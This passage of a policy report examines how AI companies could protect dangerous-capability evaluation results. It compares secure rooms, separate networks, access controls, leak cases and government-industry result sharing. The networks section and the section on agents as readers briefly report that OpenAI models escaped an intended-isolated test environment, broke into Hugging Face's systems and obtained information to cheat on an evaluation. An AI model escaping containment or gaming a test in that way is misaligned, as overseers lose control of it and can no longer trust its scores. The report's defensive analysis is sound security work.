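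Anthropic's policy also relies on wider readership. If a public risk report leaves out too much for outsiders to judge it, the company expects employees who have read the full text to be able to raise concerns. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic also asked METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate. Such checks become weaker as the need-to-know list shrinks. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, but anonymity offers little protection when only six people have read a transcript.

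The reply is therefore fairly convincing for transcripts and detailed threat models, where an extra reader adds real danger, but unconvincing for the memo. Northmere could tightly restrict access to the transcripts and threat models, and share the memo with many more employees after removing the hazardous details. It could also add to the memo how many people had read the transcripts and what their specialisms were, so that a board member could see whether anyone outside the testing team had checked the evidence.

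## Secure rooms, separate networks and remote-work rules

A person on Northmere's access list can still expose a transcript by reading it where a housemate may see the screen or a thief may take the laptop. Governments therefore restrict where people may work on secrets as well as who may read them. AI companies have published much less about their own rules.

### What makes a room fit for classified work

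US intelligence agencies keep their most closely held material in specially built rooms or buildings called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, governs these facilities. It allows staff to store, process, use or discuss compartmented intelligence only in a SCIF that an agency has accredited.

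ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) adds the building requirements. Before Northmere could start construction, an agency official would have to sponsor the project and approve the design. Builders must fix the walls, floor and ceiling permanently to one another, so that anyone who cuts through leaves visible damage and staff don't go on trusting a room that has been broken into. If people will discuss secrets inside, the construction must also keep them from being heard outside. A specialist decides whether the room needs shielding to keep nearby receivers from picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off.

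During working hours, staff can enter using an automated lock that combines at least two checks, such as a badge, a code or a fingerprint. ODNI does not accept such a lock for securing an empty room. Every SCIF also needs an intruder alarm.

A phone contains a microphone, a camera and a radio transmitter. ODNI bars radio transmitters from a SCIF unless a specialist has judged the risk low and the accrediting official agrees. Staff normally leave phones and smart watches in lockers outside. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) contains the detailed rules on portable devices.

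Some SCIFs allow "open storage", where staff can leave documents on their desks because the whole room is secure enough to act as a safe. In others, staff must lock everything in an approved container. A third type stores nothing. For example, an agency can accredit a "temporary secure working area" for less than 40 hours of use a month, or fewer than five eight-hour days.

Most classified work at companies does not involve compartmented intelligence and does not need a SCIF. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* lets contractors keep classified documents in approved safes, vaults or open storage areas. The Code's *Open storage areas* requires, among other things, an approved combination lock on the entrance, protection for large vents, and coverings on any window that someone could watch the work through. For Top Secret documents in a safe, the Code also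 requires either a cleared employee to inspect the safe every two hours or an alarm that brings a response within 15 minutes.

The contractor rule also requires staff to check at the end of each day that they have locked everything away. Notices at the doors warn people that guards may inspect their belongings, and the company may choose whom to inspect at random. An evaluator's rough notes count as classified working papers, so she must date and mark them, and destroy them when she no longer needs them. If she keeps any for more than 180 days, she must mark them as she would finished documents.

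A company would want its room to serve more than one agency. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) generally requires intelligence agencies to accept a SCIF that another agency has accredited without waiving any requirement. An agency head can waive a requirement in exceptional circumstances, but other agencies do not have to accept a SCIF that falls short of the standard. If Northmere skips a requirement during construction, it could therefore need a second room later.

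### Why classified networks are separate

A secure room gives little protection if its computers share a network with the company's email. An attacker who breaks into one email account could look for a way to reach the transcripts, and an employee could attach the wrong file to a message.

Agencies separate classified networks from other networks physically or cryptographically. A physically separate, or air-gapped, network has its own machines and cables and no connection to the internet. With cryptographic separation, classified traffic can travel over shared cables, but approved devices encrypt it before it leaves one secure site and decrypt it at the next, so anyone who taps the cable gets only scrambled data.

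Software settings alone are a weaker barrier than physical separation, because someone can change them or get them wrong. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had started in a test environment that OpenAI meant to be isolated.

Separate networks are rarely completely isolated. The UK government's *Guidance 1.2*, which covers the SECRET level, forbids staff to email SECRET information outside a "Secure Isolated Network". But it also describes "cross-domain" systems, through which staff on a SECRET network can import and export less sensitive data and browse the internet. These connections make the network much more useful, but its security then depends on the checks at the boundary.

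An air gap also does not stop someone from leaving with a memory stick in their pocket. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026) covers rooms with equipment on SIPRNet, the US military's Secret-level network. Inspectors check that every classified document, device and removable disk is under an authorised person's direct control, under guard or locked away. The checklist puts failures in its most serious category.

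Separate networks can cause dangerous-capability evaluations to underestimate a model, a problem that does not arise in ordinary office work. N4's planning score rose partly because Northmere gave it a search tool, which would not work on a network with no internet connection. Northmere could copy a large library of papers onto the network beforehand, but it would have to guess which papers N4 might look for.

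### Bringing a model to a classified setting

A government tester who typed classified questions into a company's public website would give the company those questions, so the company has to bring the model to the tester instead.

Wired reported in 2025 that Anthropic used Amazon Web Services' Top Secret cloud, where the Energy Department already had servers, for the NNSA's test of Claude 3 Sonnet. The cloud's data centres run much of the same software as Amazon's commercial service but have no connection to the public internet.

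Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the technical steps. In general, the developer supplies a copy of the model's weights and the software that runs them. Staff scan the files for hidden code and move them onto the closed network on checked disks or through a device that passes data only one way. Cleared engineers install the model, and the agency's experts then test it with prompts. The prompts and the model's responses stay on the closed network, but the agency can pass conclusions back to the company.

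Even with a classified cloud, the NNSA's testers would need to work at an approved terminal in an approved room. The cloud's main advantage is that the agency does not have to buy and maintain specialised chips at every site where people test models.

In return, the developer gives up some control, because it must trust the cloud company and the agency to protect the weights. Its uncleared staff, who know best how to elicit the model's abilities, cannot watch the test, so they cannot correct government experts who ask poor questions. Every new version must also go through the transfer again, so the classified copy can easily fall behind the model the developer is about to release. If the test is meant to inform that release, a delay of a few months could make the result useless.

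### What staff may read at home

The UK publishes detailed rules for working away from the office, and the US Defense Department publishes broader ones. The UK has three classification levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, according to the government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*. OFFICIAL covers most routine government work, so the table compares it with unclassified work in the United States.

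| Level | UK government | US Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL or unclassified | At home on the employer's equipment; paper only in exceptional cases | At home only occasionally since 2025, with advance approval |
| Secret | At home on an approved device, in private; paper only in exceptional cases with senior approval | At home on a special classified device, if telework is approved |
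| Top Secret | Never at home | At the agency only |

Under British rules for SECRET work at home, staff may not use public Wi-Fi, work where a housemate could see the screen, or discuss the work near a smart speaker. When the laptop is not in use, they must lock it in a container supplied for the purpose. Even when they leave it for a moment, they must lock the screen and remove the small key that makes its encryption work. To take a SECRET paper document home, an official needs advance approval from a senior manager and a security adviser, unless the organisation has delegated the decision. The official must also log the document out of the building.

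The UK government's *Guidance 1.4*, which covers remote working more generally, advises staff to read classified information on their employer's equipment instead of on paper, probably because an organisation can lock a lost laptop but not lost papers. A government security adviser must assess the risk and decide whether a contractor may do SECRET work outside the sites named in its contract.

For TOP SECRET material, the UK government's *Guidance 1.3* bans home working and forbids staff to take documents home "under any circumstances". To move a document between approved sites, staff need a written reason, senior approval and normally two escorts who hold Developed Vetting.

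UK staff also may not use mobile devices to work remotely on SECRET information from international partners. If a US agency shared a Secret evaluation result with the UK, an official could not read it on the laptop she uses at home for British secrets.

The US practice of setting remote-work rules by classification level comes from a Defense Department policy of January 2024. Federal News Network reports that people who work with ordinary Secret information would receive a classified telework device, while those who work at Top Secret or in a special access program would have to work on site. These rules cover the department's own staff. A contractor needs approval to store classified material, and an evaluator's flat is very unlikely to qualify.

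Contractors have a narrow exception for travel. A cleared employee may carry a classified document to a meeting, even on a passenger aircraft, but she must keep it in her possession throughout. If the trip lasts overnight, her company must arrange storage at a government site or another cleared company before she leaves, since a hotel safe is not enough.

### What the pandemic changed

The pandemic made working from home routine for many office staff, and governments revised their written policies later. The Pentagon's 2024 policy was its first formal telework update since 2012, according to MeriTalk. The UK guidance, last updated in August 2024, describes a mix of home and office work as normal for many government staff. Small encryption devices and approved laptops have made it easier to do Secret work at home, but both governments still keep Top Secret work on site.

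The United States has since reversed much of the change for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Presidential Memorandum, "Return to In-Person Work"* (2025) ended regular telework in January 2025, except where the law or existing union agreements required it. The department's *Guidance on the Use of Situational Telework* (2025) allows occasional work from home only for a compelling agency need. Fairly few people were affected. DefenseScoop (2025) cites a government count showing that almost 62,000 of more than 783,000 civilian staff worked remotely at least some of the time in April and May 2024.

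Because of the government's office-attendance policy, an official who could read a Secret document at home in 2024 may now have to read it in the office, even though the document is no more sensitive. An AI company copying the government's security practice should copy the limits for each classification level and ignore the attendance policy.

### A week in three places

Northmere's biology results are unclassified, so the company can choose its own rules about where staff may view them. Suppose it sets up a locked, windowless room with phone lockers outside and computers that have no internet connection. The room follows the same principles as a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), though no agency has accredited it.

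The tester works at home on Monday, using a laptop that Northmere manages, so the company can control which programs run on it and erase it if she loses it. She compares the headline result and the scores by task with those of earlier models, and edits the version of the memo that omits hazardous details. Developers publish similar scores, so a leak would do limited harm.

On Tuesday she goes to the office, where she and two colleagues plan new ways to elicit N4's abilities. They can open the full elicitation method and a summary of the threat model there. They book a meeting room because the salespeople at the next desks are not on the list.

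She spends Wednesday and Thursday in the secure room, where she questions the helpful-only N4, reads the transcripts with the virologists' corrections, and checks them against the full threat model. Her notes stay in the room. On Thursday she wants to know whether a figure in one transcript is already public. She has to leave the room to search, and a precise search could reveal what N4 wrote, so she looks up the general subject and downloads a whole review article.

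On Friday she is at home again, finishing the memo, and cannot remember how one transcript ended. A colleague in the secure room has no phone, and they shouldn't discuss the transcript on an ordinary line anyway, so she puts the memo off until Monday.

The last column of this illustrative table shows what changes if an agency commissions the same evaluation on nuclear weapons and classifies the results.

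| Item | Home | Office | Northmere's secure room | Nuclear version, outside a government-approved room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the agency releases it |
| Scores by task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transcripts | No | No | Yes | No |
| Elicitation method | Summary | Yes | Yes | General techniques only |
| Threat model | No | Summary | Yes | No |
| Memo | Edited version | Edited version | Yes | Unclassified version only |

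In the nuclear version, Northmere's own secure room is as unsuitable for handling the results as the open office, because no agency has approved it. The tester, who now needs a Q clearance, would probably travel to a government site to do all her work on the results. She would write the memo there, and an official would have to review any unclassified version before she took it back to Northmere. On her days at home, she could do little beyond general planning and administration.

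The change could also come without warning. Suppose N4 describes part of a nuclear weapon in answer to an ordinary physics question while the tester is at home. The text may be Restricted Data, and copies may already exist on her laptop, on Northmere's servers and in overnight backups. Forwarding the answer to a manager would create another copy, and describing it over the phone could expose it. Her safest course is probably to stop work, leave the file alone and ask the company's security officer to meet her in person. Northmere could reduce the risk by restricting tests on topics close to nuclear weapons to its secure room, where it would have fewer machines to isolate and check.

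### What AI companies have said, and what the press has reported

OpenAI's physical security is the best documented, mainly because of a *Financial Times* report from July 2025. According to SiliconANGLE, staff scan their fingerprints to enter sensitive labs, part of the company's infrastructure is air-gapped, and internal systems block internet connections by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* gives a similar account. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* attributes the information to several people close to the company. All three articles relay the *Financial Times* report, so their agreement doesn't confirm it, and none contains a company statement describing the rooms.

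A fingerprint reader on a lab door does not stop someone from reading a biology transcript on a laptop elsewhere. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) would also need sound protection, limits on personal devices, a suitable alarm and government accreditation.

In 2026, OpenAI said it was introducing isolated test environments and extra monitoring for its more capable models, according to a news item on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI made the statement after security incidents involving its models, and the isolation is mainly meant to stop a model from reaching outside systems. It may also make transcripts harder to steal, but it does not determine where employees may read them.

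When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it had introduced controls on which software could run on staff devices. The controls were meant to make its model weights harder to steal. Anthropic has not said whether evaluators must read weapons-related transcripts in a particular room.

In 2025 Anthropic said in its standard job advert that it expected staff to spend at least 25% of their time in an office, and that some jobs would require more. OpenAI commonly advertised jobs with three days a week in the office. These general attendance rules concern collaboration and recruitment as much as security. An evaluator could meet either requirement and still read transcripts at home on the remaining days.

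Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published separate location rules for evaluation results, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tester's week at one of them resembles the one at Northmere. The companies may well have strict internal rules. But a government can publish its rules for Top Secret work without revealing any secrets, and a company could likewise disclose that staff read certain transcripts only on site.

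### The cost in hiring and speed

Location rules make hiring harder. A virologist with a university laboratory in Boston may be willing to review transcripts for Northmere two days a week, but not to fly to California each time. US agencies have long used flexible working to attract recruits, according to DefenseScoop. A company competing for the few specialists in one family of viruses has even more reason to offer it.

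Extra rooms would help. Federal News Network quotes a suggestion that the Pentagon could let remote staff who occasionally need classified information use rooms at nearby military bases. Northmere could similarly rent a small secure room near a university, though it would then have a second site to guard.

Secure rooms also slow the work. Suppose Northmere has twelve testers who each need two days a week in a secure room with four desks. They need 24 desk-days a week, but the room provides only 20 from Monday to Friday. The company would have to add desks, open the room at weekends or accept a backlog that grows each week. The shortage would be worse just before a release, when everyone wants to read the same transcripts.

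A delay of this kind can affect safety as well as profits. If testers cannot finish reading the transcripts before executives decide on a release, the company may rely on an automated grader or a small sample. The UK guidance on SECRET work similarly warns officials against marking information TOP SECRET unnecessarily, because the higher label can prevent colleagues from sharing it quickly.

The restrictions are probably justified for transcripts and the full threat model. A company can block downloads to a home laptop, but it cannot stop someone in the house from photographing the screen, and a few photographs of the right transcript could help an attacker. A room without phones largely prevents this. The room would add very little protection for the headline result, the scores by task and the edited memo, and Northmere would lose time and candidates by insisting on it.

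## Permissions, access logs and what leaks have shown

Even in a secure room that keeps strangers from seeing a tester's screen, a colleague at the next terminal could open a transcript that has nothing to do with his job. Preventing that requires permissions on the file itself, so Northmere has to build its access list into software.

### Turning a list into permissions

Suppose Northmere's safeguards engineer needs twelve edited transcripts to test a new filter. She signs in with a password and a hardware key, and the system links everything she does to her account. Identity checks often fail because one login opens many services, so an attacker who takes over her account in a harmless program may reach the transcripts without another check. When a team shares an account, the log may show only that "biology-team" opened a file, so nobody can tell which member did.

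The system then compares the engineer's role with the list. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report on protecting AI companies' research methods, treats permissions based on job role as a fairly basic measure. Companies facing more serious attackers would add rules about the project, device and location, so that the engineer could open a transcript in the secure room but not from her flat. In practice, people tend to accumulate permissions, as when someone moves from training to safeguards and keeps the old ones. An administrator who maintains the storage can often read everything in it, even though the job doesn't require it.

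Her permission ends automatically after ten working days. Time limits fail when people request a year to avoid reapplying, or download copies that stay readable after the permission ends.

The tester responsible for the transcripts has to approve the request before any of this takes effect. Approval easily becomes a habit, and a tester with thirty requests to clear in a morning will probably approve them all. For the most sensitive material, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stricter rule under which nobody can open it alone. This rule is much harder to abuse, but it takes up two people's time whenever someone needs to read a page.

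The log should record the account, the file, the time and what the user did with the file, including any attempt the system refused. Logs often have gaps because a printer, a backup or a search preview may not send records to the same log. An administrator who can edit the log can delete entries about their own activity, so the strictest systems write logs to storage that nobody can overwrite. Logs can't show that someone photographed a screen, but a company can put a hidden mark in each reader's copy so that a leaked page can be traced to the person who had it. Developers should also restrict access to the log itself, because file names and searches can reveal what the testers found.

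Someone then has to look for unusual reading. Software can learn each person's normal pattern and raise an alert when, for example, the engineer opens two hundred transcripts on a Sunday. But false alerts can easily overwhelm reviewers. If forty people can open at least one restricted result and the software wrongly flags each honest reader on 1% of working days, it will produce about 100 false alerts in a 250-day working year. If Northmere has one leaker in ten years and the software flags him once, its reviewers will have to read about 1,000 false alerts to find him, and they will probably have stopped paying attention long before then. With only six readers, there would be about 15 false alerts a year, and one person could check them all properly. A short access list therefore makes monitoring more useful and also reduces the number of possible leakers.

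Finally, Northmere has to withdraw access when the engineer changes jobs or leaves. This often fails because the personnel department records her departure in one system while her permissions are in several others. Contractors' access is even harder to withdraw, since their employer may not tell Northmere that they have left.

Companies have published little about how they handle these steps for evaluation results. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of restricting a result. They disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not say how many employees could still read the findings or what software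 enforced the restriction.

### RAND's five security levels

Comparisons of AI companies' security mostly use a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND published the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and based it partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. Each level describes the attacker a company's defences should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, later adapted the scale to research methods. The last column gives examples of the access controls they added.

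| Level | Attackers it should stop | Added controls for research methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nondisclosure agreements that also cover evaluation material |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Permissions by role; need-to-know sharing; a formal leaving procedure |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal access lists; short-lived administrator rights; alerts for unusual reading |
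| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Two-person access; individually marked copies; isolated networks |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No discussion outside approved areas; staff confined to one compartment |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also have everything in levels 1 and 2. The scale's terms are now common in the field. For example, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed standard for level 5.

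RAND's 2024 levels cover model weights but not other components, such as source code and training data. Weights are in some ways easier to protect than a transcript. They take up terabytes, so a company can watch for very large transfers or limit how fast data leaves its network. A long transcript might take up only 300 kilobytes, and neither measure would catch it. Testers also have to read the transcript, while most people who use a model never need to read its weights.

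The 2026 report is a closer match, because research methods, like evaluation results, can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Northmere's elicitation method would probably fall under what the report calls "algorithmic insights". But the report does not discuss weapons transcripts as a separate kind of asset, and a company could reasonably protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2.

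### The Financial Times report of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, the report drew on security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment.

The Greek business site newmoney says the rating estimates how well the companies could resist an attack and is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model. It also cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. She warned that their protection falls well short of what is needed against sophisticated state attacks, and said they will need closer cooperation with the federal government, including access to classified threat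 assessments. Reaching a higher level would require stricter controls on staff access, which would cost money and could slow model development.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below level 3, whereas Daily Sabah and newmoney say they may have reached it. The difference matters for evaluation results because a company at level 3 should be able to stop a disgruntled employee. A company just below that level might keep out most hackers but still lose a file to someone on its own staff.

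The report is plausible but weak evidence about transcripts, because it concerns weights and Daily Sabah does not say who made the assessments. RAND's researchers also warn against using their lists of measures as a compliance checklist, so two competent assessors could give the same company different ratings. Either company might protect a small set of biology transcripts much better or much worse than its overall rating suggests.

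In their joint statement on cryptography, both companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models, though the statement was not a response to the *Financial Times*. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the companies have recruited former intelligence staff, reportedly including people from the CIA. These recruits may be good at spotting an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but they cannot help much if the company ignores what they report.

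### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the US Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He had a Top Secret clearance and worked in a facility approved for classified material. From 2022 he shared classified information with groups on Discord, a chat platform, at first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of printed documents. MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* reports that he exposed hundreds of documents. In 2024, a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

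The Air Force inspector general published his findings on Jack Teixeira's leak in December 2023. According to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*, members of the unit did not act properly after at least four security incidents. Colleagues had seen Teixeira taking notes on classified material and heard him ask detailed questions about intelligence he did not need for his work. Supervisors told him to stop, but he kept his access. They did not know he was posting the material online.

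Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, names the poor security culture in Teixeira's unit and his colleagues' deliberate failure to report concerns as primary causes of the leak. According to the inspector general, a few colleagues withheld information because they feared that security officials would overreact. If any of them had reported everything they knew, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access months earlier. The inspector general held Teixeira alone responsible for the leak but found that his unit had enabled it by supervising him badly. The Air Force took action against 15 people.

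Most of the controls that AI companies are trying to copy were already in place in the Teixeira case. Teixeira had passed a government background investigation, signed a nondisclosure agreement and worked in an approved facility. His technical job gave him access to far more than he needed to read. The inspector general found that he often worked nights with little supervision and that nobody controlled what the night shift printed. The case therefore shows failures to limit access by role, log it and withdraw it, more than failures of vetting.

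The danger was less obvious than it may seem, because many curious people read more than they should and never leak anything. A unit that treated every such incident as espionage would soon lose most of its staff. But an organisation can suspend someone's access for a week without accusing them of anything. If such pauses were routine at Northmere, a colleague who noticed something odd might be less afraid that reporting it would ruin an innocent person's career.

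### Exposures at AI companies and their contractors

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into an internal online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The reported theft did not include evaluation results, but a tester might casually mention a surprising biology score in such a forum, and permissions on the original file would not control who could read that message.

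In June 2025 *Business Insider* found that Scale AI, which later wrote the chemistry test with CAISI, had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link. The documents covered work for clients including Meta, Google and xAI, and Scale had marked some of them confidential. The reported contents were mainly instructions and examples for training projects, along with contractors' personal details. They did not include results from dangerous-capability tests. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

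The exposure shows how a confidential label can fail when the document's sharing setting lets anyone read it, though it is not evidence that the chemistry questions are at risk.

The 2026 case began with a different forum, the public one OpenAI runs for its users. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identifies the intruders as three security researchers in India, from a small firm called Hacktron. They were working under OpenAI's bug-bounty scheme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, the team entered on 25 July through a flaw in the forum's software. An error in OpenAI's single sign-on system then let them take over some employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. One account was linked to the company's code, messaging and email systems. The researchers proposed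 a harmless change to OpenAI's private code to prove they had access, and reported the problem. OpenAI reportedly fixed it within 14 hours and paid them $6,500.

The researchers say they stopped there and did not study or download the code. Tom's Hardware does not mention evaluation results, so it is unclear whether the accounts could have opened any. An attacker with worse intentions could have searched the messages. The break-in took skill and help from an Anthropic model configured for security work, whereas opening the Scale documents required only a link.

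### AI agents as readers

The Hacktron team reached OpenAI's code through an employee's accounts for AI tools. Many companies now connect such tools to their internal files so that staff can ask questions and delegate work. A tool with wide access can reveal a restricted document even without a break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants might show compartmented information to unauthorized people, and report that security staff at leading AI companies increasingly worry about this.

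Suppose a salesperson at Northmere asks the company's assistant why N4's release is late. If the assistant can search every file, it may find the release memo and summarise the biology result. Because the salesperson never opened the memo, the log records only the assistant's access, which happens hundreds of times a day.

The usual remedy is to limit the assistant to files that both it and the person asking may open. When it posts an answer in a group chat, it must use only files that everyone in the chat may open, or one cleared reader's question could reveal a transcript to twenty uncleared colleagues. The log should name both the assistant and the person it was working for.

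Some agents run without a person prompting them, such as a model that grades transcripts overnight. Northmere should give each of these agents its own account, a named person responsible for it, and access that covers only the transcripts it has to grade and expires on a set date. Northmere also needs separate rules for what counts as unusual reading by an agent, because an agent can open 1,000 transcripts in minutes as part of its normal work.

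These rules commonly fail when restricted material is copied without its restrictions. A search tool often builds its index using an account that can read everything, so the index may contain passages from restricted files. An agent's summary may lose the original document's label, and its notes from one task may remain available in the next. Northmere would need to give summaries and notes the same restrictions as their sources until a person decided otherwise.

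An AI agent that obtains information about an evaluation may also be the model being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on an evaluation. No employee leaked anything, and an access list that named only people would not have covered the models.

### Keeping test material out of training data

A model can also learn from restricted material during training. This makes later scores unreliable, and if the material included the corrected transcripts, it could also teach N4's successor to give better dangerous answers. AI companies often train models on records of their own agents' work, so a transcript could enter the training data through an agent that had only graded it.

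The simplest protection is to store restricted results where the programs that collect training data have no permission to read them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that the company review any use of sensitive research documents or evaluation data for training. They also recommend deploying the resulting model only within the same security boundary as that material, so that the public cannot query it.

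Test authors often add a second protection called a canary string, a long random sequence of characters placed in every file. Anyone preparing training data can search for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a trained model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included at least one of those files. The method fails when someone copies or paraphrases a question without including the string.

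Northmere can also compare the training data with the test questions directly. Because the trainers should not see the questions, the testers can convert short passages from them into digital fingerprints. The trainers can match these against their data but cannot easily recover the original text. The fingerprints catch exact copies but miss paraphrases. Because each method misses something, a team that finds a suspiciously high score should also try new questions that have never left the secure room.

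### Which controls the cases support

The evidence most strongly supports withdrawing access quickly and having a reporting channel that people are willing to use. Teixeira's colleagues noticed his behaviour without special software, and the leak continued because nobody cut off his access. More alerts would have done little good because his unit did not act on the warnings it had.

The exposures at AI companies support cheaper measures. Scale's documents would have stayed private if its sharing settings had required a named account by default. A separate login for restricted files would have limited what an intruder could reach from a hijacked OpenAI account in 2026. The 2023 breach is a good reason to keep discussion of restricted results out of company-wide forums. Northmere could adopt all three measures within a few weeks, without building a new room or turning away any recruits. RAND's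 experts came to a similar view, judging that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, mainly because organisations make ordinary mistakes.

The cases offer much less evidence about two-person access, hidden marks in documents or software that looks for unusual reading. None of the accounts shows these measures stopping a leak or failing to stop one. They may still be worthwhile for weapons transcripts, where a single leak could do lasting harm, but the argument for them is based on expert judgement and how they should work in theory.

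All these cases became known because someone posted the material, reported the flaw or spoke to a journalist. A foreign intelligence service that copied a transcript would try to avoid detection, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless staff and outsiders who wanted attention. None is a confirmed theft of a weapons-related transcript from an AI company, which could mean that the companies protect transcripts well or that nobody has noticed a theft.

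No public study appears to measure how often evaluation results leak. RAND's ratings are expert opinions about which attacks are feasible, not counts of attacks that happened, and the 0.1% annual chance of a leak in the earlier Northmere example was invented because there was no measured figure. GAO could count violations among cleared contractors because an outside agency inspects them. AI companies could publish a comparable number, such as how many times a year someone opens a restricted result without permission, and could do so without revealing what the results contained.

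## How results pass between government testers and AI companies

Northmere can restrict access to its own transcripts, but it cannot give its staff access to a government's. When an agency uses secret knowledge to test a model, many of the company's engineers who could fix the problems it finds are not allowed to read the results. Anthropic has published an unusually full account of one way around this problem, from its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

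### From a classified test to a list of warning signs

In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself and relies on a formal partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in place since February 2024. In an August 2025 post about the same work, Anthropic gives the starting date as April 2024. The agreement may have been made in February and the testing begun in April.

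A tester can't judge whether a model has described part of a bomb correctly without knowing the correct description, which is usually classified. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) therefore question Claude and assess its answers themselves, in a secure environment. According to Axios, the pilot tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security partnerships, says in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* that the agency has since tested successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and sent the company feedback.

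To protect nuclear information, the NNSA limits that feedback to "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Claude 4 system card, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 uses the same wording. Neither card gives an example, but a metric might be the share of questions on a broad subject that Claude answered correctly, and guidance might be advice to treat that subject with more caution.

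After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team. The list may still be classified, since some of the recipients may have had clearances. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, which they could not have built from a percentage score alone. A classifier is an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email.

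The two sides then had to check the classifier, but the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate a larger set of artificial ones, some about weapons and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

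| Material | Who produces it | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Anthropic | Use of the models in a secure environment |
| Prompts and answers from the secure tests | NNSA | High-level metrics and guidance |
| Risk indicators | NNSA | A list written for sharing |
| Example prompts | NNSA | The examples |
| Artificial prompts and classifier scores | Anthropic | The results of each round |
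| Users' conversations | Anthropic | Nothing for this test |

### What the filter test measured

In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

All the errors were missed weapons queries, which made up 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all the prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have concerned weapons (3.8 divided by 5.2). A set of 300 would contain about 219 weapons queries and 81 harmless prompts, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the weapons queries. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a hundred would still have a 44% chance of getting all 81 right.

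Even an error rate that small would matter on real traffic, because harmless conversations greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose users have 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, and 20 of them are about building a weapon. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

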